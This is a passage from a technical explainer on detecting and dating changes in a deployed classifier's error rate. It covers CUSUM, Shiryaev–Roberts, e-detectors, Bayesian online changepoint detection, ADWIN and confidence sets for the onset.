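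The analyst usually must guess the new error rate, and a guess that is too high can delay the alarm and make the estimated date too late. The sum designed for 20 per cent climbs, on average, only if the true rate exceeds 14.5 per cent. If the rate rises to 13 per cent, the sum keeps falling back to zero, and the alarm is raised only when errors happen to cluster. The date then marks the start of that cluster, which may come long after the onset.

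The *generalised likelihood ratio* uses an estimate of the new error rate instead of a guess. For each candidate onset, the analyst finds the error rate that best fits the cases since then and uses it to compute the likelihood ratio. The candidate with the highest ratio gives the estimated date, and its best-fitting rate is the estimate of the new error rate. The one-line update no longer works because each candidate has its own best-fitting rate, which changes as cases arrive, so the computation per case grows with the length of the record.

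Estimating the new error rate from the data also means that a few errors in a row can trigger a false alarm. After three in a row, the best-fitting error rate is 100 per cent, and its likelihood ratio against the healthy rate of 10 per cent is 1/0.1³, or 1,000, which reaches the threshold. Healthy data produce three errors in a row once every 1,110 cases on average, so the average run length (the mean number of cases before a false alarm) can't exceed 1,110, compared with more than 30,000 when the analyst knows the new rate. To make these false alarms rarer, the analyst has to raise the threshold or rule out implausible rates.

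A *mixture* averages the likelihood ratio over a prior for the new rate instead of taking its maximum. This gives a Bayes factor for each candidate onset, as in the windowed-evidence example, but computed from the candidate onset to the present. With a uniform prior, three errors in a row give a ratio of only 250, since the average of θ³ between 0 and 1 is a quarter. The averaging lowers the ratio to account for the analyst not having specified the new rate in advance. Mixtures generally don't have a one-line update either, but if the prior allows only a few rates, the analyst can keep a running sum for each.

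The unknown onset can be averaged over in the same way. The *Shiryaev–Roberts* statistic adds up the likelihood ratios of all the candidate onsets, where CUSUM keeps only the largest. It has a simple update too, in which Λₙ is the likelihood ratio of case n alone:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × Λₙ

Xie, Zou and colleagues explain that this is the limit of a Bayesian rule as the prior probability of a change at each step goes to zero. An analyst who keeps the separate terms can divide each by the total and read the results as probabilities of the possible dates, assuming all dates were equally plausible beforehand. CUSUM gives only a single date, without showing how close the other candidates came.

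Shiryaev–Roberts also makes the guarantee on false alarms easy to prove. While nothing has changed, Λₙ averages 1, so R rises by 1 per case on average. The expected value of R at stopping therefore equals the expected number of cases, even when the stopping point depends on the data. If the alarm threshold is R ≥ 1,000, a false alarm takes at least 1,000 cases on average. The same guarantee holds for CUSUM, because its ratio is the largest term in the sum that gives R and so cannot reach 1,000 before R does.

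After the alarm, the analyst can re-examine the stored record, treating both rates as unknown. Eckley, Fearnhead and Killick describe the standard retrospective test in *Analysis of Changepoint Models*. It splits the record at every possible point, fits each side separately and takes the split with the highest likelihood as the date. They warn that the usual large-sample theory for likelihood ratios does not apply here, so the threshold must come from results specific to changepoints. In their Bayesian version, the evidence for a split is the evidence for the data before it multiplied by the evidence for the data after it. Summing over splits, weighted by their prior probabilities, and dividing by the evidence for no change gives a Bayes factor for a change somewhere in the record. This comparison includes a model in which the rate changes partway through, which the windowed Bayes factor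 lacked. Each split's share of the sum is the probability of that date. However, vague priors on the two rates favour "no change", as they did in the earlier example with a window of 100.

### Searching only recent dates

The generalised likelihood ratio takes more computation as observations accumulate, so some versions consider only the last w candidate onsets. Tze Leung Lai developed the theory for these versions in 1998, covering dependent observations as well. According to Tartakovsky and colleagues, Lai also replaced the average run length with a local requirement that the probability of a false alarm in any stretch of w observations be at most α. If the analyst knows the new distribution or uses a mixture, a log threshold of log(2w/α) is enough to meet this requirement. With w = 300 and α = 1 per cent, the log threshold is 11.0, and the delay in the running example is about 250 cases.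 The window has to be at least about as long as the delay, because otherwise each candidate onset drops out of the search before there is enough evidence for it.

A search limited to a window of recent candidates cannot find an onset older than that window. If it covers the last 100 candidates and the alarm comes at case 1,150, the earliest date it can give is case 1,051, even though the misfit began at case 1,001. If the best candidate is the oldest one in the window, this suggests that the true onset is older, and the analyst should then search further back in the stored record. Plain CUSUM has no window, so it can give an onset thousands of cases back.

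Dating works worst when the change is weaker than expected. If the error rate rises only to 15 per cent, 300 cases add about 3.7 units of log evidence on average, while the log threshold is 11. The alarm and the date then both depend on a chance cluster of errors inside the window.

Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, instead use the window of the previous w observations to estimate the new parameters, then score the next observation with that estimate in Page's one-line update. (Lai's procedure is sometimes also called window-limited CUSUM.) Because the estimate excludes the observation being scored, the likelihood ratio still averages 1 on healthy data, and a log threshold of log 1,000 still guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000.

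This window can be much shorter, since it only has to give a decent estimate. As the required average run length γ grows, the best w grows like the square root of log γ, while Lai's window has to grow like log γ. Their formula gives a window of about 42 cases for the running example at γ = 1,000. The shorter window also makes the score noisier. With 42 cases, estimation error lowers the information per case by roughly a quarter, which lengthens the predicted delay from 155 cases to about 210, plus some time for the window to fill with bad cases.

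The sum can reach back further than w, so w sets no hard limit on how early the date can be. Just after the onset, the estimate of the new rate still comes mostly from healthy cases. A poor estimate can keep the sum near zero for a while, so the last reset can come later than it would if the analyst knew the new rate. Xie, Moustakides and Xie use estimation to help detect the change and make no claim about the date.

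### Without a full probability model

Every method so far requires the probability of each observation under the old conditions. This is easy to state for independent errors at a known rate, but much harder for the scores that Xie proposes recording for language models, because those scores may take any value and depend on earlier exchanges. The analyst may be willing to say only that the average score was no worse than some level.

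*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) builds a sequential test on statements of that kind. It uses the *e-process*, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. An e-process is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when one stops. One example is a likelihood ratio against a fully specified hypothesis. Another is the capital of a gambler who starts with one unit and plays a game that is fair or unfavourable under the hypothesis.

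Suppose each answer receives a penalty x between 0 and 1, and the healthy system's average penalty is at most 0.1, whatever happened before. Multiply the capital after each answer by

1 + λ(x − 0.1)

where λ is a stake between 0 and 10, fixed in advance. On average this factor is at most 1 while the system is healthy, whatever the distribution of x. With λ = 10/9, a penalty of 1 doubles the capital and a penalty of 0 multiplies it by 0.889. Those are exactly the factors in the running example, so for zeros and ones this bet is the likelihood ratio of 20 against 10 per cent. The bet also accepts an answer graded half wrong, for which the factor is 1.44, and it does not require the answers to be independent.

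To detect a change at an unknown time, Shin and colleagues start a new e-process at every observation. They either add the e-processes together, as in Shiryaev–Roberts, or take the largest, as in CUSUM. The result is an *e-detector*, a non-negative process whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of observations up to that time. If the alarm sounds when the process reaches 1,000, the average run length is at least 1,000, by the same argument as before. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the healthy data are too irregular to calibrate a lower threshold for the maximum, because at the same threshold the sum never triggers the alarm later than the maximum does and has the same guarantee.

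They also bound the delay without assuming a high threshold. For independent and identically distributed data after the change, the bound adds a term for the variability of the log factors to the usual ratio. In the running example, the bound is 210 cases, compared with a rule-of-thumb delay of 155. When the right stake is unknown, an average of e-detectors with different stakes is still an e-detector, but the maximum over stakes generally isn't, for the same reason that three errors in a row caused trouble earlier. The review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the number of components needed in the average depends on the threshold and on the gap between the old and new conditions.

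Shin and colleagues tested the method on the points difference in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points and that the team's average before any improvement was −1 or worse. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the alarm came in early 2015. The likely cause was LeBron James's return to the team in 2014. The alarm was sensible, but it gives a late date for the change, and the method's guarantee covers only false alarms.

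An analyst can still estimate the onset with the best starting point, but this is no longer the maximum-likelihood date if the factors are bets rather than likelihoods. Saha and Ramdas instead use e-processes to build confidence sets for the onset.

### Compared with a test on each window

The hydrological test wrongly rejects about 36 windows on average in the classifier's first 1,000 cases. CUSUM with a threshold of log 1,000 has about a 3 per cent chance of any false alarm over the same cases, but it will eventually raise one if the healthy period lasts long enough. Shin and colleagues show that giving the successive e-processes starting weights that sum to at most 1 limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The delay in detecting a change then typically grows with the logarithm of the time the model had worked well before it.

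In exchange for this control, the sequential tests need a stated alternative, or at least a class of alternatives. A sum designed for a rising error rate will not react if the rate falls. It is also not designed to detect errors that start to cluster while their overall rate stays at 10 per cent, though a tight enough cluster may set it off. The hydrological test needs no stated alternative and allows for uncertain parameters, while plain CUSUM assumes that the analyst knows exactly how healthy data behave.

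## How long should the window be, and can the choice be avoided?

The windowed methods all need a window length w, and no single length suits every stage of an incident. The online tutorial *Non-stationary coin tosses* (2024) shows this with 200 simulated flips of a coin whose probability of heads rises from 0.3 to 0.6 after flip 100. It estimates the probability from the latest 20, 50 or 100 flips. The 20-flip estimate is the closest to 0.6 at flip 120, the 50-flip estimate at flip 150 and the 100-flip estimate at flip 200. Each window does best when it has just filled with flips from after the change. Before then it still contains old flips, and afterwards a longer window could average out more of the noise without including old flips. The ideal window starts at the onset, so choosing it would require knowing the onset date, which the analyst is trying to find.

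### Noise against mixing

We can quantify the conflict using the running example, in which a classifier's error rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent at case 1,001. Suppose the analyst tracks the error rate over the latest w cases and infers a change when it reaches 15 per cent, the midpoint.

| Window length | Healthy windows above 15% | Cases after the onset until the average window reaches 15% |
|---|---|---|
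| 25 | 24% | 13 |
| 100 | 4% | 50 |
| 400 | under 0.1% | 200 |

When nothing has happened, the short window falsely indicates misfit about a quarter of the time. The long window almost never does, but for 200 cases after the onset most of its data still come from the healthy period. It can also miss a brief fault. If the error rate doubled for only 50 cases, the average in a 400-case window would rise by little more than one percentage point.

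### Trying several lengths

The hydrologists advise trying a range of windows, from the time scale of the noise up to about twice the expected length of the effect. At the upper end, the parameters can no longer compensate for the fault, but much longer windows dilute the affected days. A window as long as the whole record gives a single value rather than a curve. Longer windows are also more likely to merge separate faults, and they make the reference distribution slower to compute.

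This advice assumes that the operator knows roughly how long the effect lasts. If nobody reverses a faulty model update, its effect continues indefinitely, so "twice its length" is undefined. The practical upper limit on the window is then how long the operator can wait.

Comparing the curves also helps date the onset. With each value plotted at the last day of its window, the dip should begin on the same day at every window length, while its end should move one day later for each day added to w. An edge therefore reflects a change in the data if it stays on the same day as w changes, and is produced by the window if it moves with w. If the dip lengthens by more than the increase in w, two effects have probably merged. Trying several lengths raises the chance of a false alarm, since each length adds another test at every position.

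### What a change inside the window costs

Pambukyan and Nersisyan (2026), in *Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes Under Stochastic Switching*, calculate how much harm a regime change inside the window does. They consider a process that switches between two regimes, such as healthy and degraded, whose means the analyst knows. At each step the analyst averages the latest w observations and chooses the regime whose mean is closer to that average.

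They prove that a switch somewhere inside the window causes an error with probability exactly one half, averaged over its possible positions and both directions. The proof pairs each window with its mirror image. Take a 20-observation window in which the newest five observations are degraded and the other 15 are healthy. In its mirror image, the oldest five are degraded and the newest 15 are healthy. The averages of the two windows have the same distribution because both contain the same mixture. But the current regime is degraded in one and healthy in the other, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The two error probabilities therefore add up to one, whatever the noise distribution, and every position of the switch can be paired this way.

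The total error is therefore at most

P(w) + s(w − 1)/2

where P(w) is the error of a window with no switch in it and s is the probability of a switch at each step. The bound requires observations that are independent once the regimes are given, and either memoryless switching or one regime whose values tend to be higher throughout. With memoryless switching it is also nearly exact at the best window length when switches are rare. The usual bound counts every window containing a switch as an error, and it treats the noise more loosely. In an example with one switch per 100 observations, it recommends a window of 22 when the best length is 14.

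For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and regime means a distance Δ apart, the best length has a formula. Let κ = sσ²/Δ², find the z for which φ(z)/z = 4κ, where φ is the standard normal density, and set

w = 4(σ²/Δ²)z²

With one switch per 1,000 observations and a shift of one standard deviation, κ is 0.001, so φ(z)/z must equal 0.004. This gives z ≈ 2.69 and a window length of w ≈ 29 observations. The bound shows how the two sources of error trade off around that length.

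| Window length | Error from noise | Error from switches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7% | 0.45% | 6.1% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.95% | 2.2% |
| 29 | 0.35% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 2.45% | 2.5% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 4.95% | 5.0% |

At the best window length, most of the error comes from switches. The total error changes slowly near that length, so a rough estimate of the switch rate is enough. In Pambukyan and Nersisyan's experiments, halving κ in the formula raised the error by at most 10 per cent and doubling it raised the error by at most 24 per cent, as long as κ was no more than 0.03. An analyst who is unsure should therefore assume that switches are rarer, which lengthens the window.

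The size of the shift matters much more. The classifier's error rate moves by only about 0.3 of a standard deviation. If it moved back and forth once every 1,000 cases on average, the formula would give a window of roughly 150 cases, and the rate inferred from that window could still be wrong around 12 per cent of the time.

Pambukyan and Nersisyan study how to identify the current regime but not how to date its start, and a window chosen for one purpose may not suit the other. Their reasoning suggests a correction for dating. The average crosses the midpoint when about half the window is new, so an analyst who took the crossing as the onset would be about w/2 observations late and could subtract that lag. Even after this correction, the estimate would vary because of noise. For a shift of one standard deviation, noise moves the crossing by roughly √w observations, or about five for a window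 of 29 and ten for a window of 100.

Their result for centred windows follows the same pattern. If the decision can wait until there are as many observations after the moment being judged as before it, the number of errors a switch causes grows only with √w, because a switch must then be close to the window's centre to cause an error.

An abrupt failure can also look like a gradual one. If there are three equally spaced regimes, a jump from the lowest to the highest moves the window's average through the middle, so the analyst temporarily identifies the middle regime even though it never occurred. The analyst identifies the correct regime after three-quarters of a window, compared with half a window for a jump between neighbouring regimes.

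The Bayes filter, the best possible method for this problem, has no window. It updates the probability of each regime after every observation, using the switch rate and the full distribution of the data. With Gaussian noise and rare switches, the best equal-weight window makes about twice as many errors as this filter. Pambukyan and Nersisyan attribute the extra errors to the older half of the window, which adds noise without helping to detect a switch. Giving older observations exponentially smaller weights reduces the ratio of errors to at most 1.39. Dating an onset requires a similar filter that estimates the date.

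### Every window length at once

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a filter that treats the window length as unknown and computes a probability for every possible value. Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu independently arrived at the same calculation that year, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013).

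Its central quantity is the *run length*, r, the number of observations since the last change. A run length of r after case n means an onset at case n − r + 1, so a run length of 5 after case 1,005 means that the current conditions began at case 1,001. A probability distribution over run lengths is therefore also a distribution over onset dates. Each run length corresponds to a window that starts at one candidate onset, and the data support that run length in proportion to the evidence inside the window.

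Computing evidence for a thousand windows after every case sounds expensive, but evidence can be built up one prediction at a time. The probability of five observations is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. For the classifier, suppose every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable at the start of a run. After k errors in r cases, the probability that the next case is an error is then (k + 1)/(r + 2). Three errors followed by two correct answers have probability

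1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 × 2/6 = 1/60

which is exactly the evidence that the integral gives for that sequence. Adding a case to a window takes one multiplication.

The method also needs a prior probability of change, called the *hazard rate*, H. This is the probability that a run ends at its present length, given that it has lasted that long. Adams and MacKay let it vary with the run's length but keep it constant in their experiments, so a run of any length is equally likely to end at the next step.

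When case n arrives, each run either continues or ends. Write xₙ for the new outcome and "joint" for the joint probability of a run length and all the data so far:

joint(r + 1) = old joint(r) × p(xₙ given the run of r) × (1 − H)

joint(0) = H × the sum over all r of [old joint(r) × p(xₙ given the run of r)]

Dividing each value by the sum of all the values gives the probability of the corresponding run length. The sum is also a form of model evidence, because it is the probability of the whole record under a model in which the error rate can change at any time.

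### One update by hand

Suppose that, just after the onset, the classifier has made 100 errors in the first 1,000 cases and three more in cases 1,001 to 1,005, and that the hazard rate is 1 in 100. A full calculation would keep every possible onset date, but three candidates are enough to show the arithmetic: no change, an onset at case 1,001, and an onset at the next case, 1,006. Applied to these three alone, the recursion gives probabilities of 0.83, 0.16 and 0.01, respectively.

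Case 1,006 is an error. If nothing has changed, there were 103 errors in the 1,005 earlier cases, so the predicted probability of an error was 104/1,007, or 0.103. If the onset was at case 1,001, there were three errors in the five cases since then, so the probability was 4/7, or 0.571. If the onset was at case 1,006 itself, there were no data yet, so the probability was 0.5.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of an error | Product | Probability after |
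|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.83 | 0.103 | 0.0857 | 0.466 |
| Onset at 1,001 | 0.16 | 0.571 | 0.0914 | 0.497 |
| Onset at 1,006 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.027 |
| Onset at 1,007 | – | – | – | 0.010 |

The products add up to 0.182. The last column is each product divided by that total and multiplied by 0.99, the probability that the run continues. The remaining 0.01 is the probability that a new run begins at case 1,007. One error has raised the probability of an onset at case 1,001 from 16 to 50 per cent. A correct answer would have lowered it to about 8 per cent.

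The fixed window of 100 cases gave a Bayes factor of 0.3, slightly in favour of no change, for 15 errors anywhere in the window. Suppose ten of those 15 fell in the latest 20 cases. The window covering only those 20 has a Bayes factor of about 7,400 in favour of a new rate, enough to outweigh a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000. The recursion includes that window along with all the others, so the analyst doesn't have to choose it beforehand.

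### Reading the result as a date

In Adams and MacKay's version, the sign of a change is probability building up on short run lengths over several cases. An alarm set to sound when a run length of zero becomes probable would never sound, even though zero means that a change has just occurred. The recursion scores each new case under the old run before deciding whether that run ends, so with a constant hazard rate the probability of zero always equals the hazard rate, as the last row of the table shows. *Non-stationary coin tosses* scores the new case under a fresh prior instead, so a run length of zero there refers to the present case, not the next one. Programs using the two versions can therefore give dates one case apart on the same data.

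The distribution also covers only the latest change. If engineers repair the classifier at case 1,500, then by case 2,000 the most probable run length will be about 500, which dates the repair rather than the onset of the misfit. To date the onset, the analyst will need either a copy of the distribution saved before the repair or a retrospective analysis of the whole record.

Adams and MacKay designed the method mainly for predicting the next observation. They tried it on three real datasets:

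- 4,050 magnetic-resonance measurements taken while drilling a well, where the mean changes from one layer of rock to the next
- daily returns on the Dow Jones index from July 1972 to June 1975, where the variance changes
- dates of British coal-mining explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962, where the rate changes

On the well data, the drops in run length matched the abrupt changes in the mean. The plots for the other two datasets mark historical events, such as the start of the OPEC oil embargo in October 1973 and the Coal Mines Regulations Act of 1887. These events are reasonable illustrations but weak evidence about dating, because nobody knows when the variance of returns or the rate of explosions really changed, and the marked Act covers a whole year on a weekly plot. The paper reports no average error for the dates and no check on how often the true onset falls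 where the distribution puts it.

The method has nonetheless been widely used, because the recursion needs only the probability that the underlying model gives to the next observation. *BLAST* (2025) applies it to streams of images, and *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) adapts it to forest loss.

### Drift in machine learning

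Many classifiers have no simple formula like (k + 1)/(r + 2). Bach and Maloof (2010), in *A Bayesian Approach to Concept Drift*, extended the idea to them by training them on blocks of consecutive observations. They put a probability distribution over the latest drift point's location and used the trained models' predictions to update it by Bayesian model comparison. A recent drift point becomes more probable when models trained only on recent data predict the new labels better than models trained on older data.

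*Paired learners for concept drift*, an earlier paper by Bach and Maloof, compares a stable learner, which uses all its experience, with a reactive learner, which uses only a short recent window. When the reactive learner becomes sufficiently more accurate over that window, the method replaces the stable one. Someone still has to choose the window, whereas the distribution over drift points uses the data to weight many possible starting points.

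Bach and Maloof compared their Bayesian method with a non-probabilistic method for handling drift and a probabilistic changepoint method. Theirs was generally more accurate, faster or both. However, better predictions don't guarantee a better estimate of the onset. If the change begins at case 1,001 and a learner is trained on cases from 980 onward, the 21 old examples may hardly affect its accuracy, but its estimate of the onset is 21 cases too early.

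*Bayes Watch* (2023) presents a Bayesian changepoint method for a deployed model at the Mayo Clinic that identifies patients who need palliative care. The method looks for changes in the incoming patient data, which have many variables of different types and some missing values. It aims to find a change long before outcomes show that the model has become less accurate. It therefore dates a change in the data, which may or may not mark the start of a misfit.

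The best-known method outside the Bayesian tradition is *adaptive windowing*, or ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007. It keeps a window of recent values, such as a classifier's errors, and lets the window grow as long as the data look stable. After new values arrive, it splits the window at many points and compares the averages on each side of each split. If two averages differ by more than could plausibly be due to chance, it drops the oldest values and checks again. The threshold for this difference is valid for any values within a fixed range, so the analyst needs to choose only a tolerance for false alarms, with no prior or hazard rate.

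ADWIN's window then starts near the onset, which gives a rough date. It may still include some cases from before the change, because the algorithm stops cutting as soon as the two sides no longer differ significantly. To save memory, the algorithm also stores older values as totals for blocks of increasing size, so it can cut only between blocks. Unlike the Bayesian recursion, ADWIN gives a single starting point without the probabilities of the alternatives.

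### What the analyst has to choose instead

The Bayesian recursion replaces the choice of window length w with the choice of a hazard rate and a prior. In the worked update, the probability of an onset at case 1,001 was 50 per cent with a hazard rate of 1 in 100. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, the same cases would give a probability of only about 10 per cent. Over a longer run of cases, a change takes about 50 more cases to look probable for each tenfold reduction in the hazard rate, even if the analyst knows both error rates.

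The hazard rate has much less influence on the estimated date. When the rate is constant, every history with exactly one change has the same prior probability, wherever the change falls, so the relative probabilities of two candidate dates depend only on the data and the prior for the error rates. A poor guess at the hazard rate can make the analyst too quick or too slow to believe that something changed, but assuming there was exactly one change, it does not affect the estimated date.

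If software releases often cause trouble, an analyst can legitimately raise the hazard rate on release days. This will make the estimated onset date more precise, but it will also shift the estimate towards release days, so a match between the onset and a release will be weaker evidence that the release was to blame.

The prior on the new error rate affects both the alarm and the date. With four errors in six cases, the Bayes factor against the old rate of 10 per cent is about 118 if every rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable, but about 17 if only rates between 10 and 30 per cent are possible. A wide prior therefore makes the method oversensitive to short bursts of errors, and the most probable onset may then be the start of a chance cluster. For a moderate, lasting rise, the wide prior delays the alarm, as it did with the fixed window.

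Adams and MacKay also assume that the parameters before and after a change are unrelated, so each new run starts from the prior. This discards useful information when conditions change only a little. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) tests the assumption on a simulated classification task in which the correct rule rotates by five degrees at each of 720 steps. A version that allowed for drift and reset only partway to the prior made clearly fewer mistakes than one that assumed constant parameters and reset completely.

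The remaining drawback is computation. Each new case adds one more possible run length, so both the memory and the work per case grow with the record. A million predictions would require about 500 billion updates. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the tail of the run-length distribution once its total probability falls below a threshold such as 1 in 10,000. The average work per case then stays roughly constant, at about the expected run length, although in the worst case it still grows. But the expected run length may be very large for a model that works well for a year. *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget* (2022) studies how much storage the algorithm needs.

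Pruning can also damage the result if it discards the wrong dates, because the program can't recover them. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* describes pruning as eliminating any run length with little probability, not just those in the tail. That can include new runs, which begin with a probability equal to the hazard rate. If that rate is 1 in 100,000 and the program drops everything below 1 in 10,000, it will delete every new run immediately and never detect a change.

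## How precisely can an onset be dated, and with what guarantee?

The Bayesian recursion gives a probability for every possible onset date. In the running example, the probability would stay spread over dozens of dates however long the analyst waited, because later cases cannot help distinguish neighbouring dates.

### Why waiting stops helping

The classifier's error rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent at case 1,001, the true onset. Each step the candidate onset moves later assigns the 10 per cent rate to a case whose true rate is 20 per cent, which lowers the log likelihood by 0.044 on average. Each step earlier makes the opposite error and lowers it by 0.037 on average. Plotted against the candidate onset, the log likelihood therefore forms two random walks that start at the true onset and tend to fall as they move away from it. The maximum-likelihood date is the highest point on this curve,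 so it is wrong whenever either walk rises above its starting level. A walk that does this usually does so early, before the downward drift takes over. Distant cases affect only parts of the curve that are already far below the peak.

Hinkley (1970), in *Inference about the change-point in a sequence of random variables*, derived the distribution of the error in the maximum-likelihood date as the record grows on both sides of the onset. The error settles into a fixed distribution and does not shrink. For Gaussian data whose mean shifts by d standard deviations, the formulas in Hinkley's thesis, *Problems associated with points of discontinuity* (1969), give the chance that the date is exactly right:

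P(exact) = exp(−2 × [Φ(−d/2)/1 + Φ(−d√2/2)/2 + Φ(−d√3/2)/3 + …])

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The length of the record does not appear. For a shift of one standard deviation the chance is 28 per cent, and for two it is 64 per cent. In the classifier example it is under 5 per cent. Part of the reason is easy to see: case 1,001 has an 80 per cent chance of being a correct answer, and if it is, case 1,002 is a better candidate than the true onset.

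The probability distribution of the dating error quickly approaches its long-run form as cases accumulate on both sides of the onset. *Exact asymptotic distribution of change-point mle for change in the mean* (Fotopoulos, Jandhyala and Khapalova, 2010) bounds the difference between any probability about the error and its long-run value. For the classifier, the bound is at most 4 × 0.990ᵐ, where m is the number of cases on the shorter side of the onset. With 500 cases on each side, further data can change such a probability by at most about 2.6 percentage points, and with 1,000 by less than 0.02 points.

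The error settles at a size that depends on σ²/Δ², the noise variance divided by the squared shift. Yao proved in *Approximating the Distribution of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate of the Change-Point* that the suitably scaled error has a limiting distribution as the shift becomes small. In that limit, half of all estimates fall within about 1.5σ²/Δ² observations of the true onset, and 90% fall within about 7.7σ²/Δ². The table gives these distances for the classifier, using the average of the variances before and after the change. The approximation is roughest in the last row because the shift there is no longer small.

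| New error rate | σ²/Δ² | Half of dates are within | Nine in ten are within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 245 cases | 370 cases | 1,900 cases |
| 15% | 44 cases | 65 cases | 335 cases |
| 20% | 12.5 cases | 19 cases | 96 cases |
| 30% | 3.8 cases | 6 cases | 29 cases |

The dating errors have a long tail. When the error rate doubles, the estimated onset is typically off by 19 cases, but one in ten estimates is off by almost 100 or more.

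Hinkley also showed that the limiting distribution is the same when the analyst has to estimate the behaviour before and after the change. This result helps when going back over a long record, but it is less useful just after a fast alarm, when there may be only a few dozen bad cases from which to estimate the new rate.

To date an onset more precisely, an analyst has to get more information from each case, for example by recording graded scores instead of right and wrong answers, or several measurements that shift together. *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (Berlind, Cappello and Madrid Padilla, 2025) proves that its method recovers the exact date in the extreme case where many series change at the same moment and the number of series is large compared with the logarithm of the record's length.

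### No guarantee for a monitor that must eventually err

A single date will usually be wrong, so it is better to report a set of dates with a stated chance of containing the onset, T. Saha and Ramdas, in their 2025 paper on inference after detection, prove that for most monitors this chance cannot be guaranteed to be at least 90 per cent for every T.

A set of past dates can contain the onset T only if the alarm comes at or after T. The data are healthy until T, so the chance that the monitor raises no alarm before T is the same as if no change ever occurred. That chance falls towards zero as T grows if the monitor is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, as any monitor with a finite average run length is. With an average run length of 30,000 cases and an onset at case 30,000, the chance is about 37 per cent. No set of past dates, even one that includes every date up to the alarm, could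 then contain the onset more than about 37 per cent of the time.

Saha and Ramdas therefore use a conditional guarantee:

P(T is in the set | N ≥ T) ≥ 1 − α

When α is 0.1, the set contains the onset in at least 90 per cent of the runs in which the alarm is genuine. This guarantee is reasonable, but the procedure also produces a set after a false alarm, and nothing in the set indicates that it is worthless. Coverage across all runs can be much lower than coverage across runs with genuine alarms. In one of their simulations, with a shift of half a standard deviation at observation 500, the sets contained the onset in 90 per cent of the runs with genuine alarms but in only 55 per cent of all runs.

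The impossibility result does not apply to a monitor that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to δ. Such a monitor is slower to raise an alarm, but a simpler version of their set then contains the onset with probability at least 1 − α − δ over all runs.

### Testing each date in turn

For each date t up to the alarm, the construction tests the hypothesis that the onset was exactly t. The set consists of the dates that are not rejected.

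A candidate onset t can be too early or too late. If it is too early, the first cases from t onwards still come from the old conditions. To detect this, the analyst starts at t and works forwards, multiplying the likelihood ratios of the old conditions against the new. In the running example, each correct answer multiplies the product by 1.125 and each error halves it. If t is too late, the cases just before it already come from the new conditions, so the analyst starts at t − 1 and works backwards, multiplying the ratios of the new conditions against the old, as in CUSUM. The test statistic Mₜ is the highest value that either product reaches.

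Both products are e-processes when t is the true onset, so each has at most an α/2 chance of ever reaching 2/α. Rejecting every t with Mₜ ≥ 2/α therefore rejects the true onset with probability at most α. This bound holds wherever the record stops, which matters because the monitor's stopping point depended on the data.

One correction remains. Suppose the monitor stays silent up to t in only one healthy stream in three. A test that rejects the true onset in 10 per cent of all runs could do all its damage within that third, where it would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. Saha and Ramdas make the test stricter to match. They run the monitor on many simulated healthy streams, let rₜ be the estimated probability that it has not raised an alarm before t, and keep t if

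Mₜ < 2/(α × rₜ)

For the CUSUM monitor in the running example, rₜ is about 0.97 at case 1,000, so the threshold at α = 0.1 is about 20.6. The test typically rejects candidate 901, because the 100 healthy cases from 901 to 1,000 raise the forward product to about 39. It typically keeps candidate 951, because the 50 healthy cases from 951 to 1,000 raise the product only to about 6. Candidate 1,080, on the other side of the onset, typically reaches about 33 and is also rejected. The remaining dates need not be consecutive, because a local cluster of errors can lead the test to reject some dates and keep their neighbours.

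The threshold 2/(α × rₜ) is called *universal* because it works for any pair of distributions, but it is conservative. In the *adaptive* version, the analyst simulates many streams with the onset at t, runs the monitor on each to calculate Mₜ, and sets the threshold from the distribution of those values. This usually gives a smaller set, but the computation grows with the cube of the record's length instead of its square, and the analyst needs a parametric model of the data both before and after the change.

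### The size of the sets in simulation

Saha and Ramdas tested the sets on Gaussian data whose mean rises from 0 to 1, a shift of one standard deviation. They used CUSUM-type monitors with a threshold of 1,000. The table gives averages over 500 runs with the onset at observation 500. Coverage, size and delay are calculated only from runs with a genuine alarm.

| What the analyst knows | Set | Target coverage | Actual coverage | Dates in set | Delay |
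|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both means | adaptive | 0.90 | 0.908 | 9.3 | 13.2 |
| Both means | universal | 0.90 | 0.942 | 12.2 | 13.2 |
| Old mean; new mean at least 0.75 | adaptive | 0.925 | 0.968 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Old mean at most 0.1; new at least 0.9 | adaptive | 0.90 | 0.942 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| Old mean at most 0.25; new at least 0.75 | adaptive | 0.90 | 0.976 | 24.5 | 24.1 |

When the analyst knows both means, the adaptive set's coverage differs from its target by well under the sampling error of 500 runs. When both means are only partly known, the sets contain about 16 to 24 dates and include the onset more often than the target requires. Some of the extra width therefore arises because the method is conservative, and some because the means are not fully known.

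The same experiments confirm that waiting does not sharpen the date. Saha and Ramdas also tried a monitor with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever raising a false alarm. With the onset at observation 500, it took another 514 observations on average to raise an alarm, against 13 for CUSUM. Even with the extra data, the adaptive set averaged 9.8 dates, slightly more than the 9.3 with CUSUM.

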